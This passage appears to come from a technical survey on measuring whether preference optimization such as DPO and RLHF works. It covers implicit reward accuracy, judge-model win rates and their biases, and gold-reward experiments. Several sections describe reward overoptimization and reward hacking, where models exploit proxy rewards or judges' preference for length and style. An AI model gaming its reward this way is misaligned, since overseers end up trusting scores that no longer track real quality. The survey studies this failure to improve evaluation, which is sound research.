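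A second theorem explains how this can happen. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^{c}$ times as likely as the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the 4-to-1 pair with β at 0.1, the loss only has to fall from 0.69 to 0.63. But $c$ can be much larger. In one Anthropic conversation about internet privacy services, the preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For Pythia, $c$ is 457.6 on this pair, so at the same β the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$.

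### Answer length, disagreement and style

That extreme value mostly reflects answer length. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so every extra token makes the answer less likely. Labelers tend to prefer longer answers, which helps explain how ranking accuracy can fall below 50%. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect, but models don't generate answers according to those averages. Averaging also favors SimPO over DPO in comparisons, because SimPO trains on the per-token average.

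Disagreement among raters lowers the highest score that any model can reach. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and the held-out label comes from a single rater, even a model that always sides with the majority will match the label only 70% of the time. Wills and colleagues give the general ceiling as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta,\,1-\eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that a rater prefers one particular answer of the pair. If raters split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling is 75%. A model that scores 72% on those pairs has learned nearly everything it could, whereas 72% would be mediocre if raters almost always agreed. Taking a majority vote raises the ceiling: with three raters and a 70 to 30 split, the label matches the wider majority 78% of the time.

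Some preferences lower the reachable score further. If raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by 70 to 30, the ceiling is 70%. But a model that gives each answer a single probability or implicit reward has to rank the three, and every ranking gets at least one comparison wrong, so the model can reach only 57%. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't remove this kind of error in DPO, because the error comes from assuming that each answer has one score.

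An average score can also hide that a model responds mainly to style. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) tested four DPO models on RM-Bench, a set of pairs that varies whether the better answer also has the better style. The models ranked about 90% of the pairs correctly when the better answer had the better style, 55% to 59% when the styles matched, and only 13% to 19% when the better answer had the worse style. Their averages of 53% to 56% were close to chance, even though the models had a strong and consistent preference for the better style.

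### New prompts and new wording

Newer experiments make it harder to attribute low accuracy to noisy labels. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the models' implicit reward accuracy averaged 64.6%. Separate reward models that started from the same models and were trained on the same pairs reached 75.2%. Label noise must therefore allow an accuracy of at least 75.2%, so the implicit rewards failed to capture some preferences that could be learned from the data.

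When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers, implicit reward accuracy fell to 60.2%. In a smaller experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agree with a statement to answers that disagree, using four hand-written versions of each. On new statements, accuracy was perfect when the answers kept their original wording, but only 2%, far worse than guessing, when they were paraphrased.

Razin and colleagues trace this to how DPO-style training changes probabilities token by token. Raising the probability of one set of words can lower that of other words with the same meaning. A held-out test that reuses wording from the training data will not detect the problem.

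Accuracy held up better on new subject matter. The models trained on UltraFeedback reached 72.0% on pairs about mathematics and code, higher than on their own dataset. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in ranking accuracy. Their DPO model based on Llama 3 8B scored 64.7% on ordinary held-out pairs, 76.2% on a set with unfamiliar prompts and 61.3% on one with unfamiliar answers. Unfamiliar prompts can't by themselves have made the task easier, so that set presumably contained pairs that were easier to rank. Accuracies on different sets of pairs are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

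Preferences that differ from those in training are harder to predict. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, Tülu 3 8B DPO had an implicit reward accuracy of 55.4%, while one of the best separate reward models reached 70.0%. This gap is a fair criticism of using the DPO model to judge other answers, but only weak evidence that its training failed, because that training targeted a different set of preferences.

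### From ranking answers to writing them

Razin and colleagues used a puzzle that shows most clearly how little a model's ability to rank answers can reveal about its ability to write them. Given a network of points and links, the model must find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding a valid route is much harder than checking one. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Its implicit reward accuracy on new networks was 99.3%, but it didn't produce a single valid route, even for the networks in its training data. Training can pass the ranking test by multiplying the probability of valid routes by a modest factor, which leaves that probability tiny if it started out tiny.

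In ordinary conversation, the ability to rank answers and the ability to produce better ones are more closely related, at least early in training. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 500 prompts with those of the reference model. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs also kept falling, so a researcher could not have used either held-out measure to decide when to stop training.

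They also trained versions of the model with a weaker or stronger pull toward the reference model. The two measures moved in the same direction only when that pull was at least 1.25 times its normal strength. They speculate that widening the gap between fixed answers eventually damages the writing ability the model gained in its original training.

These results come from one small model and one dataset, and later evidence is mixed. Deng and colleagues varied β for their own method, AMaPO, which concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together, with the best results at a β of about 3. The two measures matched less closely in their comparison of three methods. Each cell below gives ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, then the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in percent.

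| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 64.7 / 18.2 | 78.1 / 22.0 | 77.3 / 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2 / 40.3 | 84.5 / 44.7 | 84.0 / 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B Base | 69.7 / 15.1 | 78.0 / 21.5 | 79.3 / 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2 / 26.8 | 81.4 / 32.1 | 82.9 / 34.5 |

DPO has the lowest win rate in every row and the lowest ranking accuracy in three of the four. In the last row, its ranking accuracy is slightly higher than SimPO's, but its win rate is 5.3 points lower. SimPO and AMaPO never differ by more than 1.5 points in ranking accuracy, and the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher win rate in only two of the four rows. Some of DPO's deficit in ranking accuracy may come from how it is measured. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by whole-answer probabilities but treat the per-token score that SimPO and AMaPO train on as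 equivalent. The two are not equivalent when the answers differ in length.

A model can score high on held-out pairs while its answers get worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Raising the model's only parameter makes the 1-point answer more likely and the 2-point answer less likely. If most preference pairs compare the 1-point answer with the 0-point answer, DPO raises the parameter, which is correct for those pairs. But this also makes the best answer less likely, so the average reward falls. Implicit reward accuracy would still be high on held-out pairs with the same mix. Real models have billions of parameters, but their answers share them too, so learning one comparison can still make the model worse at another.

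### What a held-out score supports

High implicit reward accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that training moved the model toward the labelers' choices on similar pairs. The evidence is stronger if the score is close to the ceiling set by rater disagreement and clearly beats a crude rule such as always picking the longer answer. If the score also stays high when the pairs are paraphrased, the model has probably learned more than a set of favored phrases, but none of these results show that its own answers improved.

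Ranking accuracy is best compared with the reference model's score on the same pairs, since the trained model may have inherited a high score. A low score is evidence that training fell short only if perfect training at the same β would have done better. Checking that requires several raters' votes on each pair, which most datasets don't publish. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone can shift a score by about three points, so small changes in either direction mean little.

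The most damaging result is an implicit reward accuracy near 50% on held-out pairs from the training source, when raters mostly agree on those pairs and a separate reward model does well on them. A researcher who gets this result shouldn't claim that the model learned the dataset's preferences in a way that generalizes to new pairs. People might still prefer the model's answers to those it gave before training, but only a comparison of the answers can show whether they do.

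## Measuring how often the new answers are preferred

To find out whether training improved a model's answers, a researcher has to have the model generate some. The researcher usually starts by choosing prompts, a competing model and a judge. Both models answer every prompt, the researcher randomizes which answer comes first, and the judge picks the better one in each pair. The win rate is the model's share of wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A model that wins 420 of 800 comparisons and ties 40 has a win rate of 55%. Zhang and Ranganath proved that only scores of this general form respect preference data.

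With 800 prompts, luck in the choice of prompts can move a win rate by about 3.5 points either way. A gap of 1.5 points between two methods, like the one Yang and colleagues reported for their DPO variant, could well be due to chance.

The natural way to check whether training helped is to compare the new model's answers with the SFT model's. Public benchmarks instead compare every model with the same strong model, so that results from different papers are comparable. A successfully trained model can still lose most of these comparisons, as the model from Qu and colleagues' best DPO run did.

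### Human voters and model judges

The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 30,000 votes from the site's first month. But live voting is too slow and expensive for testing every new version of a model, so most papers on preference optimization use benchmarks where a model judges the answers.

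| Benchmark | Prompts | Competitor | Judge's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions typical of a public chatbot demo | GPT-4 Turbo | Give the probability that the model's answer is better |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena | An early GPT-4 | Write its own answer, then rate the pair on a five-point scale, in both orders |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part questions | Usually none | Grade each answer out of 10 |

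An MT-Bench score is therefore not normally a win rate.

Judge models are cheap. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Style Outweighs Substance* that they spent at most about $90 on judging for an experiment that compared three models before and after DPO. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes.

Those votes showed how well GPT-4 could replace people as a judge. When both picked a winner, GPT-4 and a human expert agreed 85% of the time, while two experts agreed 81% of the time. This doesn't mean GPT-4 judged better than the experts, because a judge that always sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people prefer one answer, such a judge agrees with a random person 70% of the time, but two random people agree only 58% of the time. When people agree with each other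 on 81% of pairs, such a judge would score between 81% and 89%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. GPT-4's 85% falls within that range, which is about as well as anyone could expect it to do.

The 85% figure excludes more than a third of the comparisons, in which someone declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Counting all of these as ties lowers the agreement to 66%, compared with 63% between experts. Agreement also depends on how different the two models are, rising from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Papers on preference optimization mostly compare variants of one model, so agreement in their comparisons is probably closer to the lower end of that range.

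### Inconsistent verdicts

In recent studies, judge models often disagreed with themselves and each other. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge the same comparisons 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts flipped. The two judges agreed only 76% of the time, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Both are small, older models, but newer ones disagree too. In *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, three judge models from different companies were compared in pairs. The two judges in a pair gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, or 82% to 91% when neither declared a tie.

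Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, think such figures make judges look worse than they are. Inconsistent verdicts are most common when two texts are almost equally good, and mistakes there do little harm to an overall ranking. In a simulation and two collections of texts rated by people, the usual consistency measures correlated only weakly with how accurately a judge ranked the texts. This is a good defense of using judge models to rank varied systems, but a weaker one for comparing two similar training methods, where nearly equal pairs may decide which method ranks higher.

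Random judging errors are manageable. If a judge picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever model wrote it, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%, and using more prompts reduces the remaining noise. Errors that consistently favor one model are worse, because using more prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Position, length and length control

Position bias is the easiest to fix. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders and found that it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. In 30% of cases it favored whichever answer came first. Randomizing the order stops this bias from helping either model on average. A stricter method judges each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the same answer wins twice, which requires twice as many judgments.

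Judges may also favor their own writing. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause. They also found that wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 on math problems it could solve. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and saw its own solution while judging.

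Length is a more serious problem for preference optimization, because the training itself often makes answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself under different instructions. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

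$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + c\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the model's general strength relative to the competitor, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The number $\gamma_x$ is how hard prompt $x$ is for the competitor, and $c$ is how much this affects the model's chance of being preferred. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. After fitting the equation, the researchers remove the length term and average the predicted chances over all the prompts.

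Suppose $a$ and $c$ are zero, $b$ is 0.6 and an answer is longer than the competitor's by $s$. The predicted chance of winning is 61%, but without the length term it is 50%, so the whole advantage comes from length.

With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that dropped furthest on the leaderboard were open models trained with RLHF. One DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers were 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of such models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

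With length control, however, two answers that the judge likes equally can receive different scores because one is longer, so the corrected figure is no longer a win rate in the sense of Zhang and Ranganath's theorem. If the labelers behind a dataset wanted more detail, the correction removes credit for part of what the model was supposed to learn. It makes sense to report both the raw and corrected figures, along with the average answer length. The correction also doesn't adjust for other aspects of style, although the same regression could include them.

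### The case for tests with fixed answers

Feuer and colleagues make the strongest argument against relying on win rates from judge models. Their experiments, first published in 2024, mostly used versions of Llama 3 8B. They list 19 papers on post-training methods and datasets, eight of which relied only on judge models for their main results.

They asked four judge models to rate answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

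Next they altered the answers of their top-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions not to change the facts, lowered it by 96%.

"Style Outweighs Substance" introduces SOS-Bench to measure substance more directly. The benchmark combines 19 existing tests and has about 152,000 questions with fixed answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The paper compares three SFT models with versions trained by DPO on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard scores rose for all three, in one case from 18.0 to 40.8, while world knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and safety clearly improved for only one model.

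The claim in the paper's abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with such concrete measures is too strong. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with fixed answers. For human votes on Chatbot Arena, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.65. Eight models are too few to establish the size of these correlations, but the figures fit the worry that judge models reward substance less than people do.

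If one model labels the training data and a similar model judges the result, both may overlook errors in well-presented answers. Training can then make a model's mistakes more persuasive, which will raise its win rate. Collecting more verdicts won't expose this, because the judge will keep making the same error. A test with fixed answers can detect damage that the win rate doesn't show, because its scoring doesn't depend on the judge's preferences. Without such tests, a claim to have made a better model relies on the judge being right.

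Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. If a judge bases all its marks for an answer on one general impression, the marks will be similar, so the correlation with style doesn't prove that style decided the verdict. Feuer and colleagues also told the judge to look for a friendly tone, which explains part of the penalty for sarcasm. And the changed fact could be a small part of a long answer, as in their published example, where it is one line of a plan for building a chatbot. Still, an error in every answer should probably lower the score by more than 13%.

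But the judges' flaws don't make knowledge tests a measure of preference learning. DPO trained all three models on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and it moved them toward answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers. If the world knowledge score were the measure of preference learning, all three runs would count as failures.

In an older comparison by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave higher grades to the model with the lower benchmark score. Meta's LLaMA 13B scored 47.0 on MMLU, while a 7B model fine-tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations scored 37.3. GPT-4's average grade was 2.6 out of 10 for LLaMA's answers and 6.0 for the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuning was supervised rather than preference optimization, but a small amount of training on how to answer clearly affected the grades more than a ten-point difference in MMLU scores.

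Feuer and colleagues use their tests as proxies for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results are evidence about whether a model is better overall. They are a good reason to run tests with fixed answers alongside a win rate, but not to replace the win rate with those tests.

### Judging one quality at a time

A better way to handle a flawed judge is to have it assess separate qualities and to check its judgments against people's. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) did this for four training methods, including PPO, ORPO and KTO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model, and KTO learns from answers individually marked as good or bad.

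They started from LLaMA 7B, a model released in 2023, and used the much larger Llama 3.1 70B as a judge to compare the 7B model's answers with reference answers. Human experts rated a sample of 1,920 answers by the same criteria. The experts agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity, meaning explaining the harm or offering a safe alternative when refusing a dangerous request.

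The table gives their results on prompts from outside the training data. Higher scores are better. For factuality and conciseness, the score is the percentage of answers at least as good as the reference. The diversity score comes from automatic measures of how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
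| SFT only | 60.5 | 48.7 | 60.2 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 86.2 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 91.7 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 22.7 | 55.9 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 80.3 | 36.8 | 50.0 |

DPO and KTO have the highest factuality and by far the lowest conciseness. A judge that prefers both accurate and long answers would probably favor these two methods, and a single win rate couldn't show whether accuracy or length was the reason. The large safety gains over SFT call for some caution, because the preference training included safety examples and SFT did not.

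### Public prompts and the dataset's own

A model's win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts can also differ from its win rate on the prompts it was trained for. Janiak and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval and on held-out prompts from AlpacaFarm, the source of their general training data. On AlpacaFarm's prompts, PPO scored 77.6 for factuality, ahead of DPO at 76.5 and SFT at 74.0. On AlpacaEval's prompts, PPO scored 7.3 points below DPO and slightly below SFT. The drop in PPO's own score means little, because the reference answers may be harder to match in one set than in the other, but that difference is less likely to explain why the order of the methods changed.

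Overall rankings may be more stable than rankings on a single quality. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the order of the models barely changed. They think this suggests that the subject has only a modest effect on the judge's verdicts. The result would also fit a judge that responds mainly to style.

The judge may also differ from the dataset's labelers. For models trained on UltraFeedback, this difference is probably small, since GPT-4 rated the training answers and versions of GPT-4 judge AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A rising score on those benchmarks is decent evidence that a model learned its dataset's preferences, but weaker evidence that people will like its answers. When people labeled the data, a judge model's choices may not reflect what they cared about, so the original labelers, following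 their original instructions, are better judges of what the model learned.

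## Using a gold reward model as a stand-in for people

Having the original labelers judge a model's new answers soon becomes expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to label 10,000 pairs, and evaluating a single model on 805 prompts cost another $242. Researchers who want to test many models often replace the people with a reward model and treat its judgments as correct by definition.

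### How the design works

The researcher picks a reward model, usually a large one, as the gold model and treats its score, the gold reward, as the true preference. A language model writes two answers to each prompt, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. DPO can train on these pairs directly. RLHF first fits a second, usually smaller reward model to them, then trains the language model to raise that model's score, the proxy reward, without access to the gold reward. After training, the language model answers new prompts, and the gold model scores the answers.

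The same gold model labels the preference pairs and judges the trained model, so a higher gold reward means the trained model writes more of what its labeler prefers. Average gold reward also fits Zhang and Ranganath's theorem if the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities. In many experiments, however, the gold model always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Win rate under the gold model is then the stricter measure, because the labels don't show how far apart the two scores were.

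The gold model also gives an answer the same score every time, and scoring takes only computing time. In one experiment described below, it scored more than a million answers. At the crowdworkers' rate of about 30 cents a comparison, that many judgments would cost over $300,000.

A reward model is "gold" only because the researcher chooses to treat it that way. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), for example, treats each of several reward models in turn as gold and the others as its proxies.

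### Gold reward peaks while the proxy keeps rising

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design to study what happens when training pushes the proxy reward too far. All the models were versions of GPT-3. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues, labeled 100,000 pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main language model had 1.2 billion.

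They raised the proxy reward in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. This doesn't train the language model, but the distribution of selected answers still differs from the model's usual one, by a KL divergence of $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

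Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it still predicted the gold reward well up to $n=60{,}000$.

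With illustrative round values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gold reward on the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b=2$, a KL divergence of 4. Rewards are measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The proxy's curve bends much less, so the table uses the same formula with $b=0.05$ for it, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula that fitted the proxy well.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
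|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

The gold reward eventually falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is known as overoptimization. Someone watching only the proxy would miss the decline, even though choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same gold reward as choosing from four.

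The reinforcement learning curve also peaks, at $\log d=a/b-1$. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, so equal KL doesn't mean two methods have optimized by the same amount.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold is noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is expected to score only 1 point above average on gold. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps.

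One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" when choosing from 10 answers, but a sentence about a tornado when choosing from 100. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Larger proxies and more labeled pairs led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from the reference model. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

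Newer models show the same pattern. In the PPO experiments of *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the baseline's gold score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept climbing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three proxies using best-of-$n$ with up to 405 answers. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry proxy gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but those answers got the lowest scores from the gold model.

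### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model whose mistakes it could exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

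As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. At low values of β, most of the 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest declined less, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall more than that particular formula.

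Implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. There was no correlation among IPO models of the same size.

People labeled the pairs in this experiment but GPT-4 judged the results, so the falling win rate could partly reflect a difference in taste. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, removed that difference by using one gold model both to label the pairs and to judge the summaries. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same summarization task. With β at 0.01, DPO still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse by the standards of the model that had labeled its training pairs. The DPO loss can't prevent this because, as in Zhang and Ranganath's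 example, it can fall while the model shifts toward answers outside the dataset.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a share $p$ of the answers relevant. If the labeler compares $M$ pairs and the KL divergence can't exceed $K$, the average gain in gold reward is at most

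$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about other answers, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best of $m$ normally distributed rewards is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which grows very slowly with $m$.

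With $p$ at 1%, for example, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to $3.3\sigma$ and 100,000 limit it to $3.9\sigma$, so ten times the data raises the limit by only a fifth. The KL divergence beyond which the data limit the gain more tightly than the divergence does rises from 5.3 to 7.6. Training much beyond that point risks overoptimization with no prospect of a larger gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers available per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$.

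The slow growth is convincing, but the exact formula is less so, since plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the same proxy. The experiment also added comparisons only by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so it can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of a wider variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained language models to future work.

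A second theoretical paper shows what perfect training on a given reward would achieve. In the ideal solution from the first section, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight $w=e^{r/\beta}/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where $r$ is the reward used in training. The weights average 1 under the reference model. The average gold reward $g$ therefore changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w\,g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,w).$$

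*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to predict the effect of training, given only the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model writes three answers equally often, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and gold rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The average gold reward starts at 1.00. Perfect training on the proxy with β at 1 raises it to 1.15. With β at 0.1, the model almost always writes the third answer, and the average gold reward falls back to 1.00. The average proxy reward keeps rising, from 1.00 to 1.58 to 2.00. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when the training algorithm works perfectly.

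When training uses the gold reward itself, the best possible gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the model before and after training. When rewards are normally distributed, this agrees with the earlier belief that the gain grows with the square root of KL divergence, because each KL divergence is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ and both rules give a gain of $\sigma^2/\beta$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the formula disproves that belief.

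Their formula gives a theoretical limit against which to compare a score. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit at every KL divergence measured, while the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. A disappointing gold reward may therefore be due to the training algorithm rather than the preference data.

### Where the gold model and people part

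The gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle experiment, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". Larger reward models make such mistakes too. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tests several of them on GSM8K problems. The worst, with 27 billion parameters, had an error rate above 12% and often scored wrong solutions above correct ones. Its updated version did much better.

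The gold reward model's mistakes don't matter when testing whether the language model learned the preferences used to label its training data. If the gold reward model gives higher scores to answers about potholes, and the language model learns to write about potholes, then preference optimization succeeded. The mistakes matter when someone treats a high gold reward as evidence that people will like the answers.

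Reward model errors are harder to notice when the gold model and the proxy share them. In *UMM-RM* (2025), for example, the gold model and the proxies learned from the same preference data, so an error in the data could affect both. Averaging several reward models helps only if their errors cancel out. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports some errors that every model in a group made, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that different models may still make the same errors.

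Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones, which can hide problems. Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on labels from crowdworkers, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices they randomly reversed a quarter of the time. As the proxy reward rose, the win rate eventually fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt's labels, picking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO. With human labels and human judges, PPO did better, winning 55.1% of its comparisons, while best-of-1,024 won 50.7%.

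Overoptimization doesn't require noisy labels, since Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent ones. But clean labels can make it seem safe to train for longer than it would be with labels from real people. Adding realistic noise is an easy precaution. When Aouad and colleagues added it, about a third of the labels changed, and the slow growth with more data remained.

The most important limitation is that training can improve a model's results with a simulated labeler without improving them with people. In *AlpacaFarm*, simulated annotators and crowdworkers both compared models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. PPO on the simulated annotators' labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, as judged by those same annotators. Crowdworkers gave a model trained this way a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the SFT model it started from.

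The simulation was much better at ranking methods. When Dubois and colleagues repeated the training with human labels and human judges, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98, or 0.94 without several existing models they hadn't trained. So a gold-reward experiment can be a good way to choose a training method even when it is weak evidence of whether people would like the resulting model.

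### What a gold reward can settle

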